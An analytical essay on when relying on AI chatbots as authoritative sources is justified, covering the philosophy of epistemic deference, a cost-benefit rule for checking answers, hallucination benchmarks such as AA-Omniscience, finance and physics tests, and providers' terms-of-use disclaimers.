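# Relying on AI Systems as Authoritative Sources: Providers' Reliability Claims and Actual Use

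## What makes a source authoritative, and when relying on one is justified

People now ask AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude factual questions that they once took to a search engine, a reference book or a knowledgeable friend. They also ask chatbots whether claims they have seen elsewhere are true, and often act on the reply without checking further. The systems' *providers* advertise falling error rates, but in their terms they tell users not to treat the output as a sole source of truth. How far it makes sense to rely on a chatbot's answer depends on the system and on what the person wants from it.

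A tenant who has moved out of a flat and wants her deposit back might ask a chatbot how long a landlord may keep it, and get a number of days with a link to a government page. This is a *search task*, in which she wants candidate answers or sources that she can check against something other than the system, here the government page. She might instead paste in an online post that puts the limit at fourteen days, ask whether it is true, and get a yes. This is a *verification task*, in which she wants a ruling on whether a given claim is true. The system's verdict is then her only check, so nothing in the exchange will show her if it is wrong. Which task she is doing depends on how she uses the answer as well as what she asks. If the yes comes with a link and she opens it, she has gone back to searching.

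In the same example, the chatbot's *reliability* is how often it answers a stated kind of question correctly under stated conditions, so it can be very reliable on capital cities and poor on tenancy law. *Reliance* is acting on an answer or repeating it. The tenant overrelies when she accepts a wrong answer and underrelies when she rejects a right one. *Calibration* is how closely a system's expressed confidence matches how often it is right. If a system is well calibrated, about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are correct.

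An *authoritative source* is one whose statements people accept as settling a question, without weighing the evidence themselves. People can treat a source this way even when it does not deserve it. *Epistemic authority in the digital public sphere* (Bartsch, Neuberger and colleagues) sets two conditions for a person or technology to serve as an authority: people must recognise its advantage in knowledge, and that advantage must be real. People can easily credit a chatbot with an advantage it does not have. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi and colleagues, 2025) coined the word "Epistemia" for the condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation and leaves the reader with a feeling of knowing.

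### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Training stores the patterns of that text in billions of numerical weights, not as a list of facts with their sources. Developers then train the model further, using human ratings and tasks they can score, so that it responds helpfully to requests. When the tenant types her question, the model builds a reply piece by piece, each a likely continuation of everything before it. If a matter came up often and consistently in the training text, the likely continuation is usually true. But for a local rule that changed last year, the model may produce a wrong number just as fluently. A *hallucination* is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. *Abstention* is when the system instead declines to answer or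 replies that it does not know.

Many chatbots also search the web. The system turns the question into search queries, fetches pages, and adds text from them to the model's input. The model then writes its reply using both that text and its training. This helps with recent and obscure matters, and it gives the tenant pages to check. It can also introduce errors, because the search can return a page about another country, or the model can misstate the right page or fill a gap in it from training. Researchers therefore separately assess *source support*, which is whether the cited pages support the answer. The answer seldom shows which sentences came from a page and which came from training.

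### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that people should set aside their own opinion when a source really does know more than they do. Her book *Epistemic Authority* (2012) adopts the structure of Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, in which a legitimate command replaces the citizen's own deliberation about what to do. The review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* quotes two of the conditions she takes from Raz. Under *preemption*, the fact that an authority believes something "replaces my other reasons" for or against believing it, whereas an ordinary piece of evidence would only be added to them. Under *content-independence*, my reason for believing the authority does not depend on what the authority believes. If the authority had believed the opposite, I would have had the same reason to believe the opposite.

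A person who defers to a source still has to judge it. On Zagzebski's account, I am justified in deferring when I conscientiously judge that believing what the authority believes makes me more likely to end up with a belief that survives my later reflection. Zagzebski's *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* (2017) discusses a father who cannot accept that his son has died and dismisses one source after another. He is not conscientious in her sense, because he is trying to keep his belief and has stopped trying to find the truth. The tenant who asks three chatbots before one gives her the number she hoped for is doing a milder version of the same thing.

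The main argument for preemption rests on track records. Suppose a source is right on 90 percent of yes-or-no questions of some kind, the tenant is right on 70 percent, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 100 questions, they will disagree on 34, with the source right on 27 of those and the tenant on 7. If she can't tell which 7 they are, following her own opinion in even some of the disagreements will make her less accurate, on average, than always deferring to the source.

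But the same numbers show that preemption discards useful information. On the 66 questions where the person and the source agree, they are right 63 times, or about 95 percent of the time. Where they disagree, the source is right only about 79 percent of the time. Someone who has replaced her own reasons with the source's word will be 90 percent confident in both situations, which is too low when they agree and too high when they disagree. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (Jäger, 2016) argues that preemption gives bad results when the person and the authority already share a belief, perhaps even for the same reasons. The rival *total evidence* view avoids this by treating the authority's word as one more piece of evidence, possibly a very strong one, to be weighed with everything else. Jennifer Lackey, often a critic of preemption, argues in *To preempt or not to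 preempt* (2016) that people should neither always add an authority's reasons to their own nor always replace their own with them.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that the standard objections to preemption are stronger when the authority is an AI system. Human experts and AI systems may both overlook something a layperson knows, but an AI system's record of success tempts users to assume that it has already taken everything into account. People stuck in a bad intellectual community can sometimes notice that its authorities are biased or incoherent, but Lange thinks an AI system gives few such signs of failure. A doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an AI system's unexplained diagnosis also loses one basis for her belief without gaining another. The point about signs of failure is overstated for chatbots, which do hedge and often display steps of reasoning, though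 whether they hedge on the answers that are wrong depends on how well calibrated they are.

Lange proposes that a user should defer by default to a system that has earned authority in a domain, but should hold back or reconsider in four situations: when the claim lies outside the system's validated domain, when there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable human or machine disagrees, or when the user has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider. Lange presents this as a total evidence view, but in practice it is closer to preemption with four exceptions, since a user defers when none of them applies. That may be a virtue, because nobody has time to weigh everything. The condition about validated domains is the difficult one for chatbot users. A medical imaging system that has gone through clinical trials has such a domain, and Lange says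 that deference to systems of this kind comes close to being justified. A general chatbot answers questions about anything, and no one has tested it on most of them. Lange concludes that few current systems qualify.

### Authority or instrument

All this assumes that a machine can be an authority. The traditional objection is that it cannot, because an authority must know or understand more than the novice, and a language model has no beliefs and so neither knows nor understands anything. Rico Hauswald took up this argument in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025). He noticed that users relate to chatbots much as novices relate to experts, and saw three ways to resolve the conflict: deny that the systems are authorities, grant that they have beliefs, or change the definition of authority. According to Mizrahi's *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (2025), Hauswald changed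 the definition. On his account, deferring to a system means taking its outputs as indicators of truth that are strong enough for the user to adopt the beliefs they suggest. The outputs are suitable indicators if they are reliably related to the truth.

If reliability is enough to make a source authoritative, many things count as authorities. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell, 2026) points out that a tree's rings reliably indicate its age, but finds it unacceptable to call them an authority on it, because authority would then be nothing more than reliability. *Experts or Authorities?* (Ferrario, Facchini and Termine, 2024) takes an intermediate position. It argues that AI systems cannot be experts, because expertise requires understanding, but that they can hold a weak form of authority in some contexts.

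Mizrahi rejects even the revised definition, on two grounds. The first is that language models are "bullshit machines", in the philosophers' sense of producing talk without regard for whether it is true. Hauswald replied in early 2026 with "Why Shouldn't There be Reliable 'Bullshit Machines'?", in the journal *Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective*. The question is fair, because a system can produce reliable results without any regard for truth, as a thermometer does.

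Mizrahi's other ground is accountability, which is harder to dismiss. A person who tells someone that it is raining takes responsibility for that being true. An article in The Conversation illustrates the difference with tulips that die while their owner is on holiday. If a friend had promised to water them, the owner may feel betrayed, but if an automatic sprinkler failed, he can only be disappointed, because he relied on the sprinkler without trusting it. The post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* argues that speakers ought to stake their reputation on what they assert in public. A chatbot has no reputation of its own to lose, and correcting it does not change that. It will often apologise when told of a mistake, but *Chatbot apologies*, by Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, argues that such an apology has the linguistic form of a real one with nobody there to take responsibility.

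*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) gives the fullest statement of the objection. Almost everyone who writes on the ethics of AI agrees that a machine cannot bear moral responsibility for what it does. The paper adds a premise from the philosopher Robert Brandom, that asserting something commits the speaker to defend the claim, accept what follows from it and act accordingly. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, but does not reach for a favourite toy and run, has not really made the claim. If assertion requires this kind of responsibility and machines cannot have it, then machines do not assert, and their outputs are not testimony. The paper concludes that an output is worthless as evidence unless a human being vouches for it.

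A chatbot's answer can be good evidence for someone who knows its record on that kind of question, so "worthless" goes too far. Brandom's own example supports this. He imagines a parrot that squawks "That is red!" whenever it sees something red, and never otherwise. The parrot makes no claim, and Brandom compares it to a measuring instrument. Yet he allows that a listener may infer from the squawk that something red is there, because the two reliably go together. Sparrow and Flenady do establish that whoever draws such an inference is responsible for it. If it turns out wrong, neither the parrot nor the chatbot is to blame. They add that a person who defends a claim with "the machine said so" has offered an excuse instead of the justification the listener wanted.

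Others have tried to weaken the premise about assertion. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, find serious arguments both for and against the claim that chatbots assert. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, thinks that either chatbots do not speak at all or we have to broaden our notion of responsibility to cover them. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, thinks that users are playing a game of make-believe in which meaningless outputs count as meaningful, and that the game can still pass on knowledge, much as a scientific instrument does. Bell thinks that redefining the terms is mostly wasted effort, and that we should reason about an AI system *as if* it were a human witness whenever the differences between the two do not matter to the question. For instance, one can choose between two chatbots as one would between two rival experts,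 by asking about their track records, their biases and whether other experts agree. This seems sensible, but chatbots from different providers learn from much of the same text, so their agreement counts for less than agreement among people who worked independently.

The opacity of AI systems complicates the question of when relying on them is justified, but probably less than it first appears. *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen, 2023) argues that modern science depends on trust between people who can be held to account, and that AI tools whose workings nobody can follow do not fit into that arrangement. *Living with Uncertainty* (Peters, 2024) answers that all induction carries some risk of error, even when only humans are involved, and that demanding full transparency may hold AI to an unusually strict standard. Sparrow and Flenady, though severe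 overall, take a position close to Peters's on this point. They write that it can be enough for someone whose peers regard her judgment as sound to have watched the machine over time and found it reliable.

Whether the chatbot counts as an "authority" matters little to the tenant. When a hospital has tested an imaging system and vouches for its results, a patient can take them roughly as she would take a doctor's word. A provider that tells users to check everything has declined to vouch for its chatbot's answers in that way. A tenant who relies on the chatbot anyway is using it as an instrument, and her reliance is justified only to the extent that she has grounds for thinking it is accurate on questions like hers. She also has to decide when its answer is good enough to act on.

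### When to check

Checking costs time, and nobody can check everything. Let p be the chance that the answer is wrong, d the chance that a check catches the error if there is one, L the loss from acting on the error, and c the cost of the check, with L and c in the same unit. On average a check saves p × d × L, so it is worth making when

p × d × L > c.

Suppose 9 percent of answers to such questions are wrong and a check catches four errors in five, so p = 0.09 and d = 0.8. If a mistake would cost the tenant 200 and the check costs 2, the check is worth 0.09 × 0.8 × 200 = 14.4, and she should make it. If she is settling an idle argument and a mistake would cost her 1, the same check is worth only 0.07, and she should skip it. The check is worth making when a mistake would cost her more than about 28.

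Better systems move that point less than one might expect. If the error rate falls from 9 percent to 3, checking the 200 question is still worth 4.8, and the rate would have to fall below 1.25 percent before the tenant could skip the check. The quality of the check matters as much. Asking the same chatbot whether it is sure may catch few of its errors. If d is only 0.1, that check is worth 1.8 on the 200 question at the 9 percent error rate, which is less than its cost of 2, so the tenant has reason to find a better one. When a search returns the government page, most of the checking is already done, but a tenant given only a verdict has to do all of it herself.

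The rule also shows why the dispute about preemption matters in practice. In the earlier example, the source is right 90 percent of the time and the tenant 70 percent. Let the loss be 20, with d and c as before. If she replaces her own opinion with the source's, p is 0.10, the check is worth 1.6, and she skips it. If she still counts her opinion as evidence and finds that it conflicts with the answer, p rises to about 0.21, the check is worth 3.3, and she makes it. A person's sense that an answer looks odd can therefore help her decide whether to check it, even when she would be foolish to prefer her own view outright.

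The weakness of this calculation is that users rarely know p, the probability that the answer is wrong. A published error rate is an average over other people's questions, and the tenant needs the rate for hers. A well-calibrated system would supply it through its stated confidence. At 99 percent confidence, p is 0.01, so the check on the 200 question is worth 1.6 and she can skip it. At 70 percent confidence, the check is worth 48. If the system is badly calibrated, the calculation does more harm than good, because misplaced confidence will lead her to skip checks she needs.

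The rule also leaves open whose loss L is. Suppose the tenant herself would lose only 1, but she posts the answer to a group of forty neighbours who would each lose 5 by acting on it. A check is worth about 14.5 if everyone's losses count but only 0.07 if just hers do, so she will not make it if she follows her own interest. The neighbours are badly placed to check the answer themselves, because they see a message from someone they know, who has in effect vouched for the number, and they may not know that it came from a chatbot.

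## How the reliability of AI answers is measured

Whether an answer is worth checking depends on how likely it is to be wrong, which users have to learn from tests that other people ran. These tests, usually called *benchmarks*, are fixed sets of questions with an answer key. Testers ask a model the questions, compare its replies with the key and publish a score. Each reply can be right, wrong or an abstention. Published error rates often mislead because there are several ways to combine the counts of these outcomes into one percentage.

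### Why models guess

The usual score is *accuracy*, the share of all questions that the model gets right. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. Four researchers, three of them at OpenAI, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) that this is why hallucinations survive the later stages of training. They compare a model to a student in an exam with no penalty for mistakes, who should write something even with no idea of the answer. They then imagine two models that are identical except that Model A says when it is unsure and Model B always guesses. Some of B's guesses will be right, so B gets the higher accuracy, and a developer who goes by the benchmark will prefer it.

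"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's co-authors, and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Models tend to produce such dates because the first stage of training teaches them patterns, and birthdays follow none. Learning a thousand birthdays doesn't help a model predict the next. Kalai and Vempala had already argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that a model which predicts text well will make up some facts even under ideal conditions. The 2025 paper generalises this by linking writing to classification. A model that assigns probabilities to statements can also classify them as valid or invalid, by counting those above a certain probability as valid. The rate at which it writes falsehoods will be at least roughly twice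 its classification error rate. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should therefore get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong, even when every sentence in the text is true.

A model can avoid hallucinating by saying "I don't know", and later training could teach it when to do so. Kalai and colleagues think benchmarks discourage such admissions. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gives partial credit, but under its marking guide "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer with some made-up details. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores better than abstaining when the search finds nothing useful.

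The arithmetic here is trivial, as the paper admits. The paper also argues, but does not test, that benchmark scores keep models guessing by influencing how companies train them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same criticism of benchmarks but adds another possible cause, which is that training on human ratings rewards confident replies whether or not they are correct. If that effect is large, better benchmarks will fix only part of the problem.

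### A penalty for wrong answers

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to choose a confidence threshold t between 0 and 1 and state it in the question. A right answer then scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −t/(1−t). A model that is right with probability q should answer if its expected score is above zero:

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) > 0, which is true exactly when q > t.

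At a threshold of t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3, although the paper prints it as 2. With 80 percent confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. With 70 percent confidence, it is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should abstain. A threshold of 0.9 raises the penalty to 9, and a threshold of 0 removes it, which makes the score the same as ordinary accuracy.

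Several Indian entrance exams use or have used penalties for wrong answers, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. AI researchers had also tried them, mostly in specialized hallucination tests. Kalai and colleagues want them added to the mainstream benchmarks on which companies compete, with the confidence threshold stated openly. Testers could then ask the same questions at several thresholds and see whether the model abstains more as the penalty for mistakes rises. Kalai and colleagues concede that the scheme is still crude, because a date that is off by a day receives the same penalty as an invented law.

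In November 2025 Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently, adopted part of the proposal in a benchmark that takes off a point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to t = 0.5. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark and cites Kalai's argument as a reason for it. Models are instructed to answer only if they are confident, but are given no threshold. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the benchmark is now one of nine tests in its general Intelligence Index. A model can therefore climb that leaderboard by declining to answer instead of answering wrongly. This has begun to affect rankings. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the firm credited the Google model's rise into the top group partly to fewer hallucinations.

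### What a hallucination rate counts

AA-Omniscience began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. An automated system drew the questions from authoritative publications and filtered out those that were too easy or ambiguous. The answers are short and exact. For example, when a model is asked for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, "24.8" is right, "25" is partly right, "28.0" is wrong, and "I'm not certain" is an abstention. A second AI model marks the answers. The tested model has no web search, so the results reflect only what it can produce from training.

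The firm reports three figures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets fully right. The *net score* is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. The *hallucination rate* leaves out every question that the model got right and asks how often, on the rest, it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining or answering partly:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + abstained).

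The figures for autumn 2026 differ widely. The first row of the table comes from Artificial Analysis' November article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, the next three from the comparison in its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the last from its December leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. "Effort" is a setting for how much computation a model uses for reasoning before it replies.

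| Model and effort setting | Hallucination rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% | at most about 77% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 50% | at most about 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% | at most about 68% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% | at most about 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | about 57% | 79% |

The first four accuracies are upper limits calculated from the formulas, and the true figures may be well below them. Claude Fable 5.2, at three effort settings, held the top three net scores in December, the lowest of which was 64. No other model can have scored higher than that, which limits how many questions it can have answered correctly at a given hallucination rate. Fable's own hallucination rate is also calculated. It answered 79 percent of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67, so it answered about 12 percent wrongly, out of the 21 percent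 it did not get right. Because the published figures are rounded, the rate could be anywhere from 51 to 63 percent.

The 59 percent hallucination rate for GPT-6.2 Astra is the share of wrong guesses among the questions it did not get right, so it does not mean that most of its answers are wrong. An example with invented accuracies shows the difference, using two models that are each asked 1,000 questions and ignoring partly right answers. The first model gets 600 right and guesses wrongly on 59 percent of the other 400, so 236 of the 836 answers it gives are wrong, or 28 percent. The second gets 500 right and guesses wrongly on 4 percent of the other 500, so 20 of its 520 answers are wrong, or just under 4 percent. Someone reading an answer wants to know the share of given answers that are wrong, which cannot be calculated from the hallucination rate without the accuracy.

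Which model is better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. With no penalty, the first model scores 600 and the second 500. With one point off for each wrong answer, the second leads by 480 to 364. They tie when the penalty is about 0.46 points, which corresponds to a threshold t of about 0.32. Someone on a search task who can easily check the government page may well be below that threshold and should prefer the first model, because it offers more candidate answers. Someone who wants a definitive answer and will not check it is probably far above the threshold, which favors the second model, although it leaves 480 of the 1,000 questions unanswered.

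A low hallucination rate is also weak evidence of how much a model can answer. In September 2026, the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, 1 percent. A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have a rate of zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that its net score would also be zero, which would have put it fourth of the 36 models they tested in 2025.

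Over a year of these results, the leading model's share of wrong answers has fallen because it gets more questions right. When it doesn't have the answer, it still guesses about half the time. Claude 4.1 Opus, the leader at the launch in November 2025, got 36 percent of the questions right and had a net score of 4.8, so it answered about 31 percent wrongly and had a hallucination rate of about 49 percent. Fable 5.2 answers only about 12 percent wrongly, a large improvement, especially since the firm has meanwhile removed questions that had become too easy. Yet its hallucination rate is about the same or slightly higher. The comparison is imperfect because the questions it still misses may be unusually likely to draw wrong answers. The two Gemini models have much lower hallucination rates.

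All these numbers depend on the settings. Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11 percent at high effort but 4 percent at medium. A company that can choose the setting after seeing the results can make its model look somewhat better. Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra described its scores as "the maximum at any effort". Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told the magazine that the model's technical documentation did not always properly explain how OpenAI had run the tests. Users of the ordinary chatbot get one setting, usually with web search, so neither the company's best score nor a test without search gives the error rate they will encounter.

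### From general knowledge to pensions and tax

Even a carefully run general test is weak evidence of how reliable a model is in a particular subject. When Jackson and colleagues split their first results by field, models from three different companies led the six fields, so the best model overall was often not the best for law or health. Also, the questions that matter most to people are seldom requests for a single fact.

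Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026) tested 18 models on 121 questions about pensions, tax, debt, savings and similar matters. Saturn is a British company that sells AI software to financial advisers, so it stands to gain if the public distrusts general chatbots. Randall (2026) gives the fullest account of the method in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*. Saturn asked each question five times, because the same model can reply differently to the same words, and assessed more than 10,000 replies. Excluding one retired model, the other 17 failed 57 percent of the time on average.

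A reply "failed" here if it lacked any figure, rule, warning or deadline that Saturn required. This *all-pass* scoring lowers results quickly. If an answer needs ten elements and a model supplies each of them 95 percent of the time, independently, it will pass only about 60 percent of the time. Other all-pass tests also give low scores. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the best model in September 2026 fully met the requirements on 33.2 percent of tasks in GDP.pdf, a test of questions about long professional documents.

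Out of every 100 replies, 57 failed. Based on Randall's breakdown of the failures, about 32 of those left something out, three or four invented a rule, about one relied on outdated regulations, and the remaining 20 or so failed in other ways. The share of replies that stated something false was therefore probably well below 57 percent, and a headline that chatbots give wrong answers most of the time overstates what Saturn found.

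The strict standard is still defensible. A reply that explains a pension withdrawal correctly but leaves out the deadline can cost the reader as much as a false one, and the reader is less likely to notice the problem because every sentence is true. Some of the outright errors were also serious. *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), published by the Chinese financial site 金融界 and based on a Financial Times report, describes how Claude Haiku 4.5 explained a pension rule in a way that could have exposed a saver to a £17,500 tax charge. In another test, a model told student borrowers that they could stop repaying their loans by moving abroad, under a rule that does not exist.

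Even within personal finance, pass rates varied widely. The models passed 54 percent of the time on the easiest questions, which needed no calculation. They passed 12 percent of the time on scenarios with several interacting tax rules, and Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026) reports that some models failed 99 percent of those. The best model, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning switched on, passed 61 percent overall but only 33 percent of the hard ones. Free models failed 63 percent of the time and paid ones 49 percent. This difference matters because people who cannot afford an adviser are also the most likely to use a free chatbot.

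AI advice looks better when it is judged on whether it points in a sensible direction. Vereckey, in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, an article from the MIT Sloan business school, reports that AI advice pushes people to save more, diversify their investments and take less risk as they age, though it often adjusts poorly to shocks such as unemployment. Saturn checked whether someone could act on the details, so both results can be true of the same model. A person deciding whether to start saving can rely on a chatbot more safely than someone filling in a tax return.

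These results can't be used to predict a model's score on financial questions from its score on general ones. Fable's 79 percent on AA-Omniscience and Opus 5's 61 percent on Saturn's questions come from different models, different kinds of question and different marking.

### When the answer key is wrong

Saturn's marking assumes that Saturn's own answers are right. That assumption recently failed in theoretical physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists. The problems are routine research calculations, most of which adapt a known method to a new case, and a world expert would typically need about a day or less to solve one. The answers are numbers or sequences of numbers that nobody could plausibly guess. GPT-6 Astra, which could search the literature and write and run its own programs, got 49 of the 50 right at an average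 cost of under $3 per problem. Without web access, it got 46.

Astra ultimately failed one problem, but the researchers initially counted several more as errors because its answers differed from the key. When they went back to the experts who had supplied those problems, they found subtle mistakes in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected them, Astra's answer was right in every case. The problem it still failed asks for an equation that would produce a given curve. No other model solved it either, and the researchers concede that its solution involves some play on the wording.

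Errors in an answer key distort the scores of the best systems most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a key of 50 answers contains five errors, and that a system makes one error, on a different problem. It will score 44, and five of its six apparent mistakes will be errors in the key. A perfect system would score 45. A system that gets only 27 right, with its errors spread evenly, will show about 26 apparent mistakes, of which only about three are due to the key. Errors in the key therefore matter little while models are weak, but once models are strong, they account for most of the apparent mistakes. Other physics benchmarks may already have reached this point. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-marked leading benchmarks and found broken evaluations, with models close to the maximum score. Chandra and colleagues also noticed that models scored higher on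 their problems than on some older sets that looked easier to the researchers.

Correcting the answer key after seeing the results introduces its own bias. People recheck answers where a strong model disagrees with them and seldom where it agrees, so a mistake shared by the expert and the model will stay in the key and count as a success. Shared mistakes are possible here because some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their own problems. The researchers also found two problems that did not fully specify which conventions to use, and they adjusted the marking to accept the models' choices, which can only raise scores. They ran the full test only once per model, so a second run could produce slightly different scores.

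Still, the result would be hard to dismiss, because when an expert redoes a calculation and gets the same unguessable number as the model, the most likely explanation is that both are right. Experts could check for the opposite bias with little effort by reworking a random sample of the problems on which the key and the model already agree. In parts of mathematics, a program can verify a formal proof step by step, so testers need no key. No such program exists for a pension question, and the best available key is still a careful specialist's answer, worked out with the current rules at hand.

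The score also applies only to this kind of problem. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*, gave five models a different set of theoretical physics problems in the same month. The models solved between 49 and 68 percent of the problems that required deriving published results, and between 19 and 74 percent of those that changed the theory's conditions and required working out what followed. Chandra and colleagues stress that a well-posed calculation comes late in research, after somebody has decided what is worth calculating.

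On the kinds of questions it covers, though, a result like Astra's changes what it means when a check disagrees with the system's answer. If a physicist is less accurate than the system, the mistake is more often hers, as with the tenant using the better source. She should therefore treat a disagreement as a reason to recheck her own calculation. The rule for when to check an answer does not account for this, because it assumed that a check can only catch errors.

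## What providers say about reliability

Few chatbot users ever read a benchmark, so what they hear about reliability comes mostly from the provider, through the contract they accept when they sign up, a line on the screen, the announcement of a new model, and published rules for how the models should behave. These sources read differently because they serve different purposes. For example, a contract is written for when something goes wrong, while an announcement is meant to win users. For each source, it is useful to ask whether the tenant can learn anything from it about p, the chance that her answer is wrong, and whether it commits the provider to anything.

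### The contract

The best-known warning of this kind is in OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since January for users outside Europe. The terms say users should not treat output as their "sole source of truth" or as a substitute for professional advice. Because the clause says "sole", the tenant is within the rule if she also opens the government page that the chatbot links to, but if she acts on the chatbot's "yes" alone, she is doing roughly what the clause warns against.

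Where this clause first appears in OpenAI's terms, it is only advice. A later disclaimer, in capitals, makes it a promise by the user, who agrees that she "will not" rely on output in this way and that she uses it at her sole risk. She must also evaluate output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate, before she uses or shares it. Read literally, this requirement applies to trivial questions as well as those where money is at stake. A user who weighs the effort of a check against the likely loss will skip many checks, and so will breach the requirement quite often.

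OpenAI also forbids people to use output about a person for any purpose that could have a legal or material effect on that person, such as decisions about credit, jobs, housing, insurance or medical care. A landlord breaks this rule if he asks ChatGPT whether an applicant sounds trustworthy and turns her down because of the reply. The rule is less clear for someone who asks about himself. Its examples are of decisions "about them", which suggests that OpenAI had in mind people with power over others. Read literally, though, it also stops a man from describing his own rash and acting on the answer. OpenAI can hardly mean that, since it publishes its models' scores on health questions and says in *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on its August models, that it hopes to widen access to "trustworthy health intelligence".

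OpenAI's privacy policy is stricter. In the March 2026 version, quoted by ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks companies' legal documents, OpenAI tells users not to rely on the factual accuracy of output and omits the qualifier "sole". A user trying to follow both documents would not know whether to treat a ChatGPT answer as one source among several or not to treat it as a source at all.

Other providers ask for much the same. ITPro's *'That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today'* compared several companies' terms and found OpenAI's phrase almost word for word in the terms of xAI, maker of the chatbot Grok. The table lists these alongside Anthropic's consumer terms, the notice for Google's document assistant NotebookLM as quoted by ConductAtlas, and Microsoft's Copilot terms, which took effect in October 2025 (Microsoft, 2025).

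| Provider and product | What it concedes | What it asks of the user |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | Output may not always be accurate | Don't use it as a sole source of truth or instead of professional advice; evaluate it before using or sharing it |
| xAI, Grok | The service may contain errors or inaccuracies | Don't use output as the sole source of truth or as professional advice |
| Anthropic, Claude | Outputs may not always be accurate; actions may go wrong | Confirm output independently before relying on it |
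| Google, NotebookLM | Features are experimental and may be inaccurate | Evaluate output carefully; don't rely on it for medical, legal or financial matters |
| Microsoft, Copilot | It can make mistakes and may not work as intended | Check before deciding or acting; don't rely on it for important advice |

No test could prove the statements in the middle column wrong, because any source that ever errs, even an encyclopaedia, "may not always be accurate". The commitments are also mostly one-sided. OpenAI does not warrant that its services will be accurate, and it caps its liability at $100 or a year's payments, whichever is greater. It also says the terms are the entire agreement between the two sides, so a percentage on a launch page is not meant to be part of the contract. Courts may not fully enforce such clauses.

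What OpenAI promises users depends more on where they live than on the technology. Its *Europe Terms of Use*, which also cover Switzerland and the United Kingdom, contain the same accuracy warning as its US terms, including the phrase "sole source of truth". But OpenAI promises more in the European terms. It undertakes to provide the service with "reasonable skill and care", leaves consumers their statutory rights, and applies the $100 liability cap only to business use.

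Under its *Service terms* (2026), OpenAI protects customers who build products on its models against claims that the output infringes someone's intellectual property, with some exceptions. A provider can therefore make promises about a language model's output even though the output is unpredictable, but OpenAI makes none about whether the output is true.

### "For entertainment purposes only"

Microsoft's warning went further than its rivals'. Its consumer terms of October 2025 included the sentence "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only", followed by the advice in the table. The line spread on social media in early April 2026, when Microsoft was already facing a backlash over how heavily it had built Copilot into Windows. According to ITPro, people compared the line to the small print of psychics and ghost hunters. Briefly's *Microsoft says Copilot isn't just 'for entertainment purposes'*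 set it beside chief executive Satya Nadella's praise for Microsoft 365 Copilot on an earnings call in January.

A Microsoft spokesperson responded that the phrase was "legacy language" from Copilot's launch as a search companion in Bing, that it no longer reflected how people use the product, and that the next update would change it. Windows Central's *Microsoft dismisses a trending Bing-era disclaimer* told readers they had no reason to worry.

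This explains where the phrase came from but not why it was still there. Versions since 2023 had described the services as "for entertainment purposes". In its summary of changes, Microsoft said it rewrote and reorganised the terms in October 2025 to make them "clearer and simpler", but the new version added "only", which made the sentence stronger. The phrase hadn't suited a search companion either, since people use search companions to find information.

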